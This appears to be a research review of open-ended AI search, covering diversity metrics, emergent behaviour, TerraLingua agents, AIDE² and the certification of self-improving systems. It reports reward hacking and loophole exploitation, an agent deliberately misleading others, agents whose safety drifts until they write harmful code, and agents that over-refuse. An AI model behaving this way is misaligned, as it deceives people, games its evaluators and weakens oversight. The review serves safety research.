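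Semantic coverage could easily reward such patterns, because it measures the spread of the captions, not of the images themselves. A captioning model will usually describe whatever image it is given. If it describes one busy pattern as a wailing siren and another as a field of feathers, the two count as very different ideas. The same model selected the images and wrote the captions, so a pattern that satisfied the agents may have misled the captioner in the same way. Earle and colleagues compare these patterns to adversarial attacks, which are images designed to mislead a network. The patterns also resemble the evolved pictures from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*.

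The way coverage is calculated makes this worse. Suppose three images lie at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and the program starts at 0 and may pick two representatives. It picks 0 and 10, so the score, which is the radius needed to include the third image, is 1. Adding a single odd image at 5 would raise the score to 5, while adding a thousand copies of the image at 1 would not change it. The score therefore increases with outliers and may not reflect repetition. In a real archive of 2,000 images, 200 to 400 patterns would be uninterpretable, enough to supply all 100 representatives, though Earle and colleagues do not report how many they did supply.

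The other measures would not reveal the problem either. Semantic recall uses only the best image for each object, so junk elsewhere in the archive does not lower the score, however much there is. Tree balance does not depend on what the images look like. Earle and colleagues also calculated a fifth measure, *semantic fidelity*, which averages how closely each image matches its nearest object name. It fell as they added personalities. They attribute this to less mode collapse, since an archive full of copies of one sharp image would score well. But the uninterpretable patterns would also lower fidelity.

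They propose captioning the same image several times to see how much the descriptions vary, which could show whether a pattern reliably suggests one thing or can suggest almost anything. Recalculating the scores without the uninterpretable images would also help, as would asking people to compare the archives without knowing who made them. Until somebody runs these checks, the personalities' higher scores are good evidence that the archives changed, but weaker evidence that they became more interesting.

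The results are also specific to the models tested. Earle and colleagues published them in May 2026, and the newest model they tested, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushroom-like forms. The smaller Gemini models tended towards busy patterns, and two small open models from the Qwen family produced little else. Assigning agents at random to different Gemini models also gave lower semantic recall than using Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. More recent models might do better, but the Gemini 3 Pro result shows that this can't be assumed. Testing them is expensive, since an archive of about 10,000 images with full memory costs around $10,000.

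### Sameness beyond Picbreeder

The agents' narrow tastes may be part of a wider tendency of language models to give similar answers, which Jiang and colleagues call the "Artificial Hivemind". They put 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers to each prompt from every model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings. Different models also gave similar answers. When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

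The evidence for it is weaker than it appears from these numbers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that the original study used pairs of answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and such answers naturally have little in common. They instead measured pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them were above 0.8. When Jiang and colleagues used a decoding method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of all pairs were above 0.8, so some excess similarity remains.

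Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the original claim that the time metaphors formed two clusters, rivers and weavers. In the original paper's data, rivers appeared in 90.2% of answers, while weaving was one of many rare comparisons, at 3.3%. The river metaphor still dominates, but people have compared time to a river for millennia, and without a matched set of human answers we can't tell whether the models are narrower than people on these prompts.

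Studies of other tasks do include human answers for comparison. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports Wenger and Kenett's finding that models' answers to standard creativity tests were substantially more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in structure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. The larger drop may partly reflect a shared format, because Patel and colleagues compared whole lists of uses rather than individual ideas. Still, there is no sign that newer models are becoming more varied on their own.

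These results mostly concern what models write, whereas in Picbreeder random mutation produces the images and the model only selects. They apply more directly to OMNI-EPIC, where a model also invents the tasks. But models may also have similar tastes. According to *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models agreed with each other several times more than with human readers about which sentences in a text matter. A panel of different models could therefore bring less variety to a search than its size suggests.

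### Where sameness comes from, and what might reduce it

One explanation is *typicality bias*. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that raters tend to prefer familiar text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that traced the collapse to this stage of training.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the sameness starts earlier. In two families of open models, answers were already very similar after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, before any training on preferences. They then trained a raw model on examples of how to write a metaphor, leaving out the topics they planned to test. It still kept repeating particular comparisons for four of the five topics. Adding one example that compared a topic to food had no effect,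 but five to seven copies could change the answer. Much of the sameness therefore seems to come from pretraining, with later training bringing it out and strengthening it. Bao and colleagues' results on absent effects also suggest this. If the same is true of taste, an open-ended search could not solve the problem just by using a rawer model as its judge.

Changing the prompt helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a startling poet, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the embeddings of the answers became much more varied. The most common idea also fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%. Measured variety and hard-to-interpret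 results also increased together when models were given personalities in Picbreeder. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise found that prompting made individual ideas more novel while the models stayed within a shared range.

Another remedy is Verbalized Sampling, in which a model lists several answers with a probability for each, and one is drawn at random according to those probabilities. In Picbreeder, the model could give a probability of choosing each of the 15 images, and the parents could be drawn the same way. This would select less favoured images more often than always taking the top choice, and it would be less arbitrary than replacing a quarter of the decisions with random ones. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) instead adjusts the model's weights. On a test of naming unrelated words, this cut the share of answers taken up by each model's ten most-used words from 25.5% to about 15%.

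More variety is useful only if the results are good, and *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) warns that raw diversity scores mislead when many outputs are poor. Earle and colleagues changed noise, memory and personalities separately, so it is unknown whether combining them would bring the agents closer to people or just fill the archive with more grey patterns.

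## Which behaviours count as unexpected

Nobody asked for the grey, busy patterns that appeared when models with a thousand personalities took over Picbreeder. Researchers often call such results *emergent*, but they use the word for at least five different things:

| Kind of result | What it means | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | Nobody asked for the outcome | Look for the outcome in everything people supplied, including the score, prompts, worked examples and starting points |
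| Unpredicted | Nobody foresaw it | Have people who know the set-up write down what they expect before they see the results |
| Scale-dependent | It appears only when the system is large enough | Change the size, keep everything else the same and search again |
| Loophole | It raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure | Measure the goal in a second way, or close the loophole and see whether the success survives |
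| Recall | A model reproduces something from its training data | Search the data, or repeat the experiment with a model that never had access to such material |

A result can be unexpected in several senses at once, or in one sense but not another. When ASAL searched for varied Boids simulations, it had no target, so the flocking it found was unspecified, but it was hardly unpredicted, because Boids is a model of flocking. Conversely, a search can achieve a requested outcome in a surprising way.

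Predictions have to be about kinds of outcome, not exact details, or every screen of static would count as unpredicted.

### Surprises before foundation models

Evolutionary searches were surprising researchers long before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand anecdotes of such surprises, chosen from 90 submissions. It defines a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, so whether an outcome counts depends on the experimenter as well as the program. It also warns that hindsight bias makes other people's surprises look obvious once someone has explained them.

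Exploiting a loophole in the objective is probably the most common kind of unexpected behaviour. In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but got tall, rigid bodies that scored well by falling over. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

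Changing a score to close one loophole can leave another open. The researcher Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and first scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that started lowest. Some creatures then evolved into long poles with a heavy head. They kicked off and toppled head first, swinging the foot of the pole high into the air, and scored nearly ten times as well without jumping.

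Other loopholes look like learning. In one experiment, simulated animals had to find out during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks ignored most of their sensory input, because food and poison always alternated and a network could succeed by eating every other object. When the researchers randomised the order, this trick stopped working.

Some unexpected behaviours exploit errors in the simulation even though the score is reasonable. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and almost immediately got nearly perfect solutions. They produced forces too large for the computer to store, which the simulator sometimes recorded as zero. Because a small force meant little stress on the aircraft and pilot, these solutions received a perfect score. Running the evolved software in a more accurate simulator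 would expose this kind of loophole.

In one striking case, Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Ofria's program tested every mutant in isolation and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs as random as those in the normal environment, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster outside it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

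None of these programs had learned from human writing, so recall cannot explain the results. The collection is therefore good evidence that variation and selection alone can produce behaviours that nobody specified. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have predicted them, since the experimenters described their expectations afterwards. It also does not show how often surprises happen, because Lehman and colleagues picked the best stories and did not count uneventful runs.

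### When the prompt requests the outcome

ASAL's self-replicating rule is a clear example of a requested outcome, because Kumar and colleagues prompted for "one cell" and then "two cells". They left only the mechanism unspecified, since they did not write a rule for division.

The prompts stop at two cells, so a researcher could run the rule for longer and see whether each cell divides again. If they do, the rule goes beyond what the prompts described. If the pattern stays at two cells or breaks up, the search may only have found a way to match two pictures.

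Kumar and colleagues also requested the Particle Life "caterpillar", but they present it as an example of the effect of scale, because it needed at least 1,000 particles. They connect this with physicist Philip Anderson's observation that "more is different", meaning that large systems can behave in ways that their parts do not.

The threshold may instead exist because a few dozen dots are too few to draw a recognisable caterpillar, however they move. Someone could check this by arranging different numbers of dots by hand in the shape of a caterpillar and using CLIP to measure how well each picture matches the prompt. If CLIP also needed about 1,000 dots to recognise the hand-made caterpillar, the threshold would come from image resolution, not from how particles interact.

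The new forms in Lenia are better candidates for results that nobody specified, since that search had no prompt. But Kumar and colleagues centred the search space on a pattern that Bert Chan, who introduced Lenia, had already found, so the search began near a known success. Starting the search from random settings would show how much of the forms' lifelike appearance came from that choice.

### Moving platforms and levers

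Faldor and colleagues present OMNI-EPIC's moving platforms, buttons and levers as evidence of how far the system went beyond its three starting tasks, which had no moving objects. But they also gave the models other material.

The prompt for inventing tasks asked the model to be specific about movement if a task involved moving objects, and suggested drawing inspiration from video games. It also had a place for worked examples of environment code. In one example published with the paper, a robot crosses lava on a boat that starts moving when the robot presses a button. People had therefore already supplied a moving surface and a button to activate it, and the lever is a small change from that. Platform games have used moving surfaces, buttons and levers for decades.

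Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out similar environments in the models' training data, but they believe the environments are new because they searched online and did not find the same ones. This search is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the environments could still be new combinations of familiar parts. They also argue that even familiar environments would be useful for training agents, which is true but does not show that these environments are new.

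A better test of recall would use a simulator with invented objects and rules, described to the model only in the prompt, so that knowledge of existing games would help it less. Researchers could also compare early and late tasks in a long run. Faldor and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a growing archive of discoveries might lead the model beyond human data.

Generated tasks can contain loopholes too. In one task from the shorter runs, the robot had to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The generated code counts the task as solved if the robot is touching the wall, so a robot could pass by driving around the box and bumping into the wall. Someone who saw only the task description and a successful result might think the robot had planned to use the box as a step.

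### A society of language-model agents

*TerraLingua*, published in March 2026, studies language-model agents that live in a simulated world and have no score to maximise. The world is a 50-by-50 grid with 20 agents at the start. The same model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, controls all of them. At each step, an agent receives a description of its surroundings and picks one action, such as moving, giving or stealing energy, reproducing, or writing a note. It can also send a message to nearby agents.

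Agents use energy at every step, regain it by eating, and live for at most 100 steps. Offspring inherit slightly altered personality traits, such as honesty and dominance. Notes can outlast their writers, and other agents can read, edit, carry or destroy them.

A separate language model, which the researchers call the AI Anthropologist, analysed the logs after the runs had finished. It labelled the agents' behaviour, scored each note from 0 to 5 for novelty compared with all earlier notes in that run, and traced which notes had influenced which. The researchers also calculated the complexity of the notes from their vocabulary, grammar, compressibility and predictability.

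They tested eight conditions, with five runs of up to 3,000 steps each. These are averages for six of them:

| Condition | Steps the population lasted | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Prompt encouraged creativity | 108 | 9.62 |
| No motivational prompt | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Memory of 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.84 |
| Plentiful food and memory of 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |
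| Agents could not see notes after writing them | 2,251 | 3.29 |

Agents that were told to be creative wrote many notes but neglected to look for food or reproduce, and soon died out. Populations with plentiful food also died out early, but the food may not have been the cause. That condition changed two things at once, and a longer memory on its own also shortened survival.

The agents shared energy, formed groups and divided up work. They wrote a "collaboration wiki" and rules for sharing resources. In one run, their notes included orders for everyone to report to a particular place, calls for freedom from such orders, and later a threat against anyone who collaborated without permission. One agent wrote a note warning of poor food in the south and stated in its reasoning that it wanted to mislead the others.

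*TerraLingua* presents these results as evidence of cumulative culture. In the standard condition, the longest chain of notes that built on each other averaged 175 links. But most notes scored zero for novelty and only 0.4% scored above 3, so much of a long chain could consist of minor edits. The average complexity score was 0.68, compared with 0.60 when agents could not see existing notes. This modest difference supports the idea that shared notes help. Chains were also shorter when agents could not see the notes, but that is less informative because agents can hardly build on notes they cannot read.

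Much of the behaviour was at least partly specified. In the standard prompt, the researchers told agents that they had no set goal, but listed "explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight" among their options. Agents still helped each other when the researchers removed this prompt, but that version kept the personality traits, which included describing a highly dominant agent as "assertive, controlling, leader-like". Another version removed the traits but kept the prompt. No version removed both, and giving and stealing energy were always on the list of actions. The wiki and the detailed sharing rules are better candidates for unexpected behaviour, because nothing in the prompts or action list described them.

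It is harder to rule out that the agents were recalling patterns from training. Their model had learned from human text, which is full of wikis, constitutions and manifestos, and the researchers attribute the agents' cooperative tendency to chatbot training. The exact sequence of orders and replies depended on what happened in the run, but the model may have seen similar exchanges in training. One test would be to describe the same world in invented symbols instead of words such as "being" and "energy". If agents still developed rules for sharing, the incentives in the world would be a more convincing explanation. All the experiments started with 20 agents, so they also cannot show whether any of this depends on scale.

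### Less reward hacking along a lineage

Unrequested changes can also be welcome. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that reward hacking became less common in a lineage of agents, although they had not measured it when selecting the agents.

In the AIDE² system, one agent repeatedly rewrites the program of another, which does AI research tasks such as training a model or improving an algorithm. The research agent sees a public score while it works. The system then grades the research agent's final solution on private data, and keeps a rewrite only if the grade beats the best so far. In the main run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites over eight days and kept seven.

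Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking on a type of task that had not been used in selection. The agent had to speed up *kernels*, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. It could see how fast each kernel ran on its own with a fixed test input. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network and measured how much of the speed-up remained.

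They did this for 38 pairs, each consisting of a kernel and a training program, and averaged the speeds over three runs. A pair counted as reward hacking if both of these were true:

- The kernel alone was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original.
- Less than half of the speed-up survived in training, or the kernel crashed there.

A kernel that ran three times as fast on its own but only 1.1 times as fast in training would count. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages:

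| Agent | Reward hacking | Pairs (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 21 |
| After rewrite 47 | 39% | 15 |
| After rewrite 85 (final) | 32% | 12 |
| Designed by people | 39% | 15 |

The final agent beat the human design by only three pairs, which could easily be chance. The fall in reward hacking from 21 to 12 is larger. If the pairs were independent and the two agents equally prone to reward hacking, a gap at least this large would appear about once in 15 comparisons. The pairs may not be independent, for example if one kernel appears with several training programs. Both agents also worked on the same pairs, so comparing them pair by pair could make the evidence stronger or weaker.

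The scoring also leaves some doubt about what changed, because it does not distinguish a deliberate trick from a kernel that happened to suit the test input. A kernel with no apparent speed-up can never count as reward hacking, so an agent could lower its rate by producing fewer kernels that appear fast. This is less likely because the later agents were generally better at optimisation, but the rate among apparently fast kernels would be more informative.

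The change also seems related to selection, which never measured reward hacking on kernels but did penalise something similar. AIDE² graded solutions on private data, so it favoured agents whose solutions also did well on data they could not see. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current best on the public score.

The cause of the fall in reward hacking is unknown. The final agent adds a reminder to every request for code, telling the model that hidden data will determine the score and that it should prefer robust solutions. That reminder alone could reduce reward hacking. Another new rule penalises suspiciously high scores, but when the researchers replayed it on other held-out tasks, it never changed which solution the agent chose. Removing the reminder from the final agent, or adding it to the original, would test its effect. AIDE² also completed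 two other runs, and testing their agents on the same pairs would show whether the fall was limited to one lineage.

The final agent also included a patch for one task's scoring script, which failed on every test case if any single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues note with interest that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. The patch seems to have made the score more accurate. However, it could also have raised the agent's grade without improving its research, so fixing the script and seeking a higher score would have led to the same change.

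### New behaviour and new capability

A system shows a new behaviour when it does something its predecessors did not do. It has a new capability only if they could not have done it with the same time, budget and instructions. The fall in reward hacking is a change in behaviour but may not be a new capability, since the original agent might have written more robust kernels if given the reminder.

There is good evidence for new behaviour that nobody specified. The clearest examples are the anecdotes from digital evolution, because those programs had no human examples to reproduce. With foundation models, the evidence is stronger for particular combinations and sequences of ideas, such as the dispute over orders in *TerraLingua*, than for the ideas themselves. None of the studies recorded predictions beforehand, so it is difficult to judge how unexpected the results were.

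The best evidence of new capability in these studies also comes from AIDE². Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents on four benchmarks that had not influenced selection:

| Benchmark (higher is better) | Original agent | Final agent | Designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning competitions (percentile) | 67.8 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Research code (improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
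| Weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The original and final agents used the same language model on each benchmark, so the gains came from the program around it. The final agent switches between several strategies when progress stalls and keeps its prompts short. On two of the benchmarks, its prompts were about one-fiftieth as long as the original's by the end of a run, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

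The largest gain was in weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. In all three runs, the final agent found much the same improvements to a forecasting program. The original agent and the human design each found a comparable solution in at most one run, so the search seems to have made a rare success reliable rather than created a new ability.

Selection rewarded better research ability, so the gains were specified even if the methods were not. Getting better at improving other agents would have been less directly specified. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this by letting the agent from rewrite 47 direct the search in place of the human-designed agent. After three runs each, the average grades were almost identical, at 0.780 and 0.782.

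## Can an open-ended search be judged safe in advance?

Nobody predicted that reward hacking would become rarer in the AIDE² lineage, and the next unpredicted change in such a system could be dangerous. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, trace the problem to a tension between creativity and control. They compare two societies, one where scientists study whatever they like and share everything, and another where a central agency decides what they study and restricts what they share. The first will probably discover more, but its discoveries may include better biological weapons.

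Control is difficult partly because three things can come apart in an open-ended search:

- **The ideal objective** is what the researcher really wants, which normally includes not harming anyone.
- **The explicit incentives** are what the algorithm actually rewards.
- **The agent incentives** are what the resulting agents pursue, if they are able to learn.

In ordinary optimisation, the reward is close to what the designer wants. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentives are more of a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good. Biological evolution, for example, selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence. It also produced people who use birth control, because their desires differ from what evolution selected for.

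Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every such difference as a failure. They argue that much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, exists because people pursue more than reproduction. Tying agents tightly to the search's incentives might therefore prevent some of the best results. But the process doesn't guarantee that the agents' own aims will be good.

Attempts to breed or introduce animals for a purpose have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. However, an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecosystem without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Unlike the people who released the toads, the fox breeders controlled which animals reproduced in every generation.

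The three researchers gave few confident recommendations, but they proposed experiments on small, harmless systems:

- **Forked runs:** run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random seeds. If the copies end up with similar results, the outcome is at least partly predictable.
- **A learned controller:** train a program to choose a search's incentives when the ideal objective is fully known, to see how far anyone could steer the search.
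- **Selective discovery:** try to fill the wanted categories of the Innovation Engine without ever producing a high-scoring image in a forbidden one. A simpler version is to find as many robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.
- **Automatic interpretability:** develop tools that can explain agents whose structure no person designed.
- **A second simulator:** train POET's walkers in one simulator and test them in a more realistic one, as a stand-in for the real world.

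Selective discovery comes closest to judging safety in advance, because the search has to recognise a bad region before entering it.

### The argument from unpredictability

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that unpredictability undermines any guarantee of safety. They published a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They imagine a system that makes ever more novel scientific discoveries, one of which might be the recipe for a dangerous virus. Their reasoning has three steps:

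1. An open-ended system always goes on to produce artifacts that today's observer predicts less well.
2. Nobody can put a limit on the harm from artifacts that they cannot predict.
3. A verdict that the system is safe today therefore does not extend to its later artifacts.

The first step follows from the definition of novelty. Sheth and colleagues also restate it in terms of probability:

$$\forall t<t'\ \exists t^*>t':\quad \mathbb{E}[P_{M_t}(A_{t'})]>\mathbb{E}[P_{M_t}(A_{t^*})]$$

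Here $M_t$ is the observer's model after $t$ artifacts, and $P_{M_t}(A)$ is the probability it gives to artifact $A$. This version does not strictly follow. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, and the observer gives one artifact a probability of 0.5 in every run, but gives a later one 0.9 in half of the runs and 0.2 in the other half. The later artifact has a higher average loss (0.86 against 0.69) but also a higher average probability (0.55 against 0.5). The flaw is minor, because the argument works just as well if it uses the loss instead of the probability.

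The second step is a bigger problem, because a search can be unpredictable and still harmless. The program in the discussion of definitions, which adds one random digit at a time, is open-ended under a suitable loss, and nobody can predict its later strings, but it only prints digits on a screen. Nobody could have predicted Picbreeder's skull either, but the site's small networks could produce nothing worse than an unpleasant picture.

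The 2026 version of the paper expresses the verdict as a risk that has to stay below a threshold. One simple way to write such a condition is

$$R_t(T)=\mathbb{E}\big[h(A_T)\mid M_t\big]\le\varepsilon$$

where $h(A_T)$ is the harm from artifact number $T$, $\varepsilon$ is the most risk that people will accept, and the average reflects what the observer knows at time $t$. Certification fails if the system passes now but some later artifact would not, so that $R_t(t+1)\le\varepsilon$ but $R_t(T)>\varepsilon$. For example, with a threshold of 1%, an observer might put the risk from the next artifact at 0.5% and the risk from the thousandth at 5%.

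Certification could fail in this way, but it need not, because novelty does not constrain $h$. For the random digits, $h$ is always zero, so the risk stays at zero however unpredictable the strings become. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a parallel failure, in which a system's alignment with human values breaks down over time. The same is true of certification failure.

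They also contrast open-ended systems with agents trained on a reward, whose behaviour is easier to predict because people know what the training favours. This advantage is real but limited. Karl Sims knew exactly what he was rewarding and still did not expect tall creatures that fell over.

### Updating the verdict

Both risks in the certification test depend on an observer who learns nothing after today. A real observer can keep watching, and in a learnable system this improves their predictions. With the loss $1-t/T$, an observer who stopped after 10 artifacts has a loss of about 0.90 on artifact 101, while one who has seen the first 100 has a loss of about 0.01. In such a system, verdicts about the next artifact become more reliable over time, but verdicts about the distant future do not.

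The definition does not guarantee this much. In other open-ended systems, even the next artifact may keep getting harder to predict, and experience may help only slightly. Updating also helps little if the first dangerous artifact causes irreversible damage.

Hughes and colleagues treat the loss of learnability as a safety failure in itself. Once people can no longer understand what a system produces, they cannot supervise it properly, and by definition it is no longer open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues therefore regard human understanding as a minimum requirement for any system worth building. But understanding is not enough for safety, because a system that published better and better instructions for making poisons could be very easy to learn from.

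### Limits that work without prediction

Limiting the harm a system can do does not require predicting its behaviour. A robot whose motors are too weak to injure anyone is fairly safe around people whatever it learns to do. Similarly, a failed training task in OMNI-EPIC mostly wastes computing time because everything happens in a simulation. Hughes and colleagues point out that the danger grows when an open-ended system acts directly on its environment. Sheth and colleagues recommend sandboxes, which are environments with no access to the outside.

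Such limits block only the routes to harm that they cover. A virus recipe can be harmful as soon as somebody reads it, even if the program that wrote it never left its sandbox. Sandboxes are also software, and evolutionary searches have a long record of finding errors in the software that runs them.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, gives a mathematical version of the same idea. A gate inspects every change that a system proposes to itself. At step $n$, it accepts an unsafe change with probability $\delta_n$ and a safe one with probability $\mathrm{TPR}_n$. Scrivens asks for two things at once:

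$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\mathrm{TPR}_n=\infty$$

The first keeps the total risk finite, and the second means useful changes never run out. If the chance of accepting an unsafe change is 0.5% at the first step and halves at each step after that, the total risk over an endless run is at most 1%.

The gate has to become stricter and stricter. If it works by classification, and safe and unsafe changes partly look alike, it ends up rejecting almost everything. Scrivens proves that both conditions cannot hold for such a gate when the risk falls at the rates people would normally choose, though some very slow rates are exceptions. In one calculation with a million steps, the best possible classifier accepts about 87 safe changes, while a gate that requires proof of safety accepts about 500,000.

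The simplest proof of this kind uses distance. Suppose a system's behaviour is 2 units away from anything dangerous, and changing its parameters by one unit can shift its behaviour by at most 4 units. Any parameter change smaller than 2/4, or 0.5, units is then safe. Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The gate accepted 35.2% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided the estimated limit on how much a parameter change could shift behaviour was correct.

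So a method can guarantee safety in advance without predicting which change comes next. But somebody must first define what counts as dangerous, which is easy for a robot near a wall and very hard for a scientific idea. The method also keeps the system close to a known safe point, so people would have to establish that a new point is safe before the system could go further.

### What no general test can do

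A stronger argument against advance certification does not depend on novelty. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) considers a system that runs another program in the background and switches to a different goal if that program ever finishes. A test that always correctly classified such systems as safe or unsafe would also show whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so no such test can exist.

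The theorem rules out a universal test covering an unlimited future, but not a test for one particular system or one that sometimes returns "don't know". Simulation can show how a deterministic system will behave over a fixed period. For an open-ended search, that would mean running it in isolation and examining the results before anyone uses them, which would take as much computation as the search itself.

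*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about gates. If programs can run for any length of time, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Exhaustive checking does work if the number of proposals is limited and each evaluation has a time limit, but only for the score that the gate measures, which can rise in every round while the true score falls.

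These results favour building systems that are easier to check over searching for a test that works on every system. The drawback is that some good systems will fail the check. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, any method that never certifies an unsafe agent must also fail to certify some safe ones.

### How quickly a verdict can expire

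Experiments on agents that learn from their own experience suggest that an old safety verdict can become wrong quite quickly. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent work through the software problems in SWE-bench for three rounds and store the strategies it had learned. They then asked it to write harmful code:

| | Before | With stored strategies |
|---|---|---|
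| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced the harmful result | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The underlying language model was the same in both cases, so testing the model alone would have missed the problem. In a separate experiment, several models trained on data they had generated, and all became less safe.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also found that safety declined when the experience was harmless. Giving agents records of past refusals helped, but also made them refuse legitimate requests. In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had learned from experience usually completed more tasks than unchanged agents, but had safety failures that the unchanged agents did not.

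This is good evidence for Sheth and colleagues' conclusion that one test at the start is not enough, but weaker evidence for their explanation. The agent became less safe even though the SWE-bench tasks were ordinary programming problems, not increasingly novel artifacts. The cause seems to be that the agent changed, which can happen in any system that keeps learning, open-ended or not.

### Speed, novelty and safety

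Sheth and colleagues also claim that open-ended systems face a three-way trade-off between the speed at which they produce artifacts, the artifacts' novelty, and safety. In 2025 they wrote that improving two of these "often compromises the third". In 2026 they made the much stronger claim that it "necessarily degrades the third".

The claim that the trade-off is unavoidable is supported mainly by examples. Drug discovery may need slow, careful exploration, games can tolerate more risk, and self-driving cars need quick responses but little novelty. These examples show that people's priorities differ between fields, but they don't show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

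Their one empirical case is OpenClaw, an AI agent for personal computers that became popular in early 2026. They report that it gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while ClawHub, the catalogue where users share new skills for it, grew to more than 5,400 entries. They also report that a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in ClawHub, but according to the source they cite, Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched*, those vulnerabilities were in the agent itself, then called Clawdbot.

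Other facts in the Kaspersky article would have supported their argument better. Nobody moderated the catalogue, and in less than a week people published over 230 malicious plugins on ClawHub and the code-sharing site GitHub. But one example can't show that every fast project has to be unsafe, and the problems the article describes are uploaded malware and an agent with insecure default settings. Safer defaults and some moderation might have prevented much of this without making the skills less novel, although moderation would probably have slowed the catalogue's growth.

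The strong claim would be false if a single change improved speed and novelty without reducing safety. A better automatic checker might do that, but the answer depends on how people measure safety. Suppose 1% of artifacts are dangerous. An old checker handles 100 artifacts a day and misses 10% of the dangerous ones, while a new checker handles 1,000 and misses 5%:

| | Old checker | New checker |
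|---|---|---|
| Dangerous artifacts per day | 1 | 10 |
| Missed per day | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Missed per 1,000 artifacts | 1 | 0.5 |

The new checker misses a smaller share of dangerous artifacts but lets through five times as many per day. To keep the daily number at 0.1, it would have to miss no more than 1% of them. Greater speed therefore makes safety harder to maintain, but better technology can in principle compensate.

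*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) provides some evidence that models can improve without becoming less safe. Its method locates the part of a language model responsible for refusing harmful requests and penalises changes to that part during further training. Safety scores stayed above 95%, and the models' abilities improved as much as they did without the penalty. However, the experiment did not measure speed or novelty, and refusing harmful requests is only a small part of safety. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise says that drift towards unsafe behaviour does not mean that usefulness and safety must conflict.

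A weaker form of the claim is reasonable. With a given method and a fixed budget for checking, someone who wants more artifacts, or stranger ones, will usually have to accept more risk. Sheth and colleagues advise making this choice openly at the design stage, and their advice holds even if only the weaker form is true.

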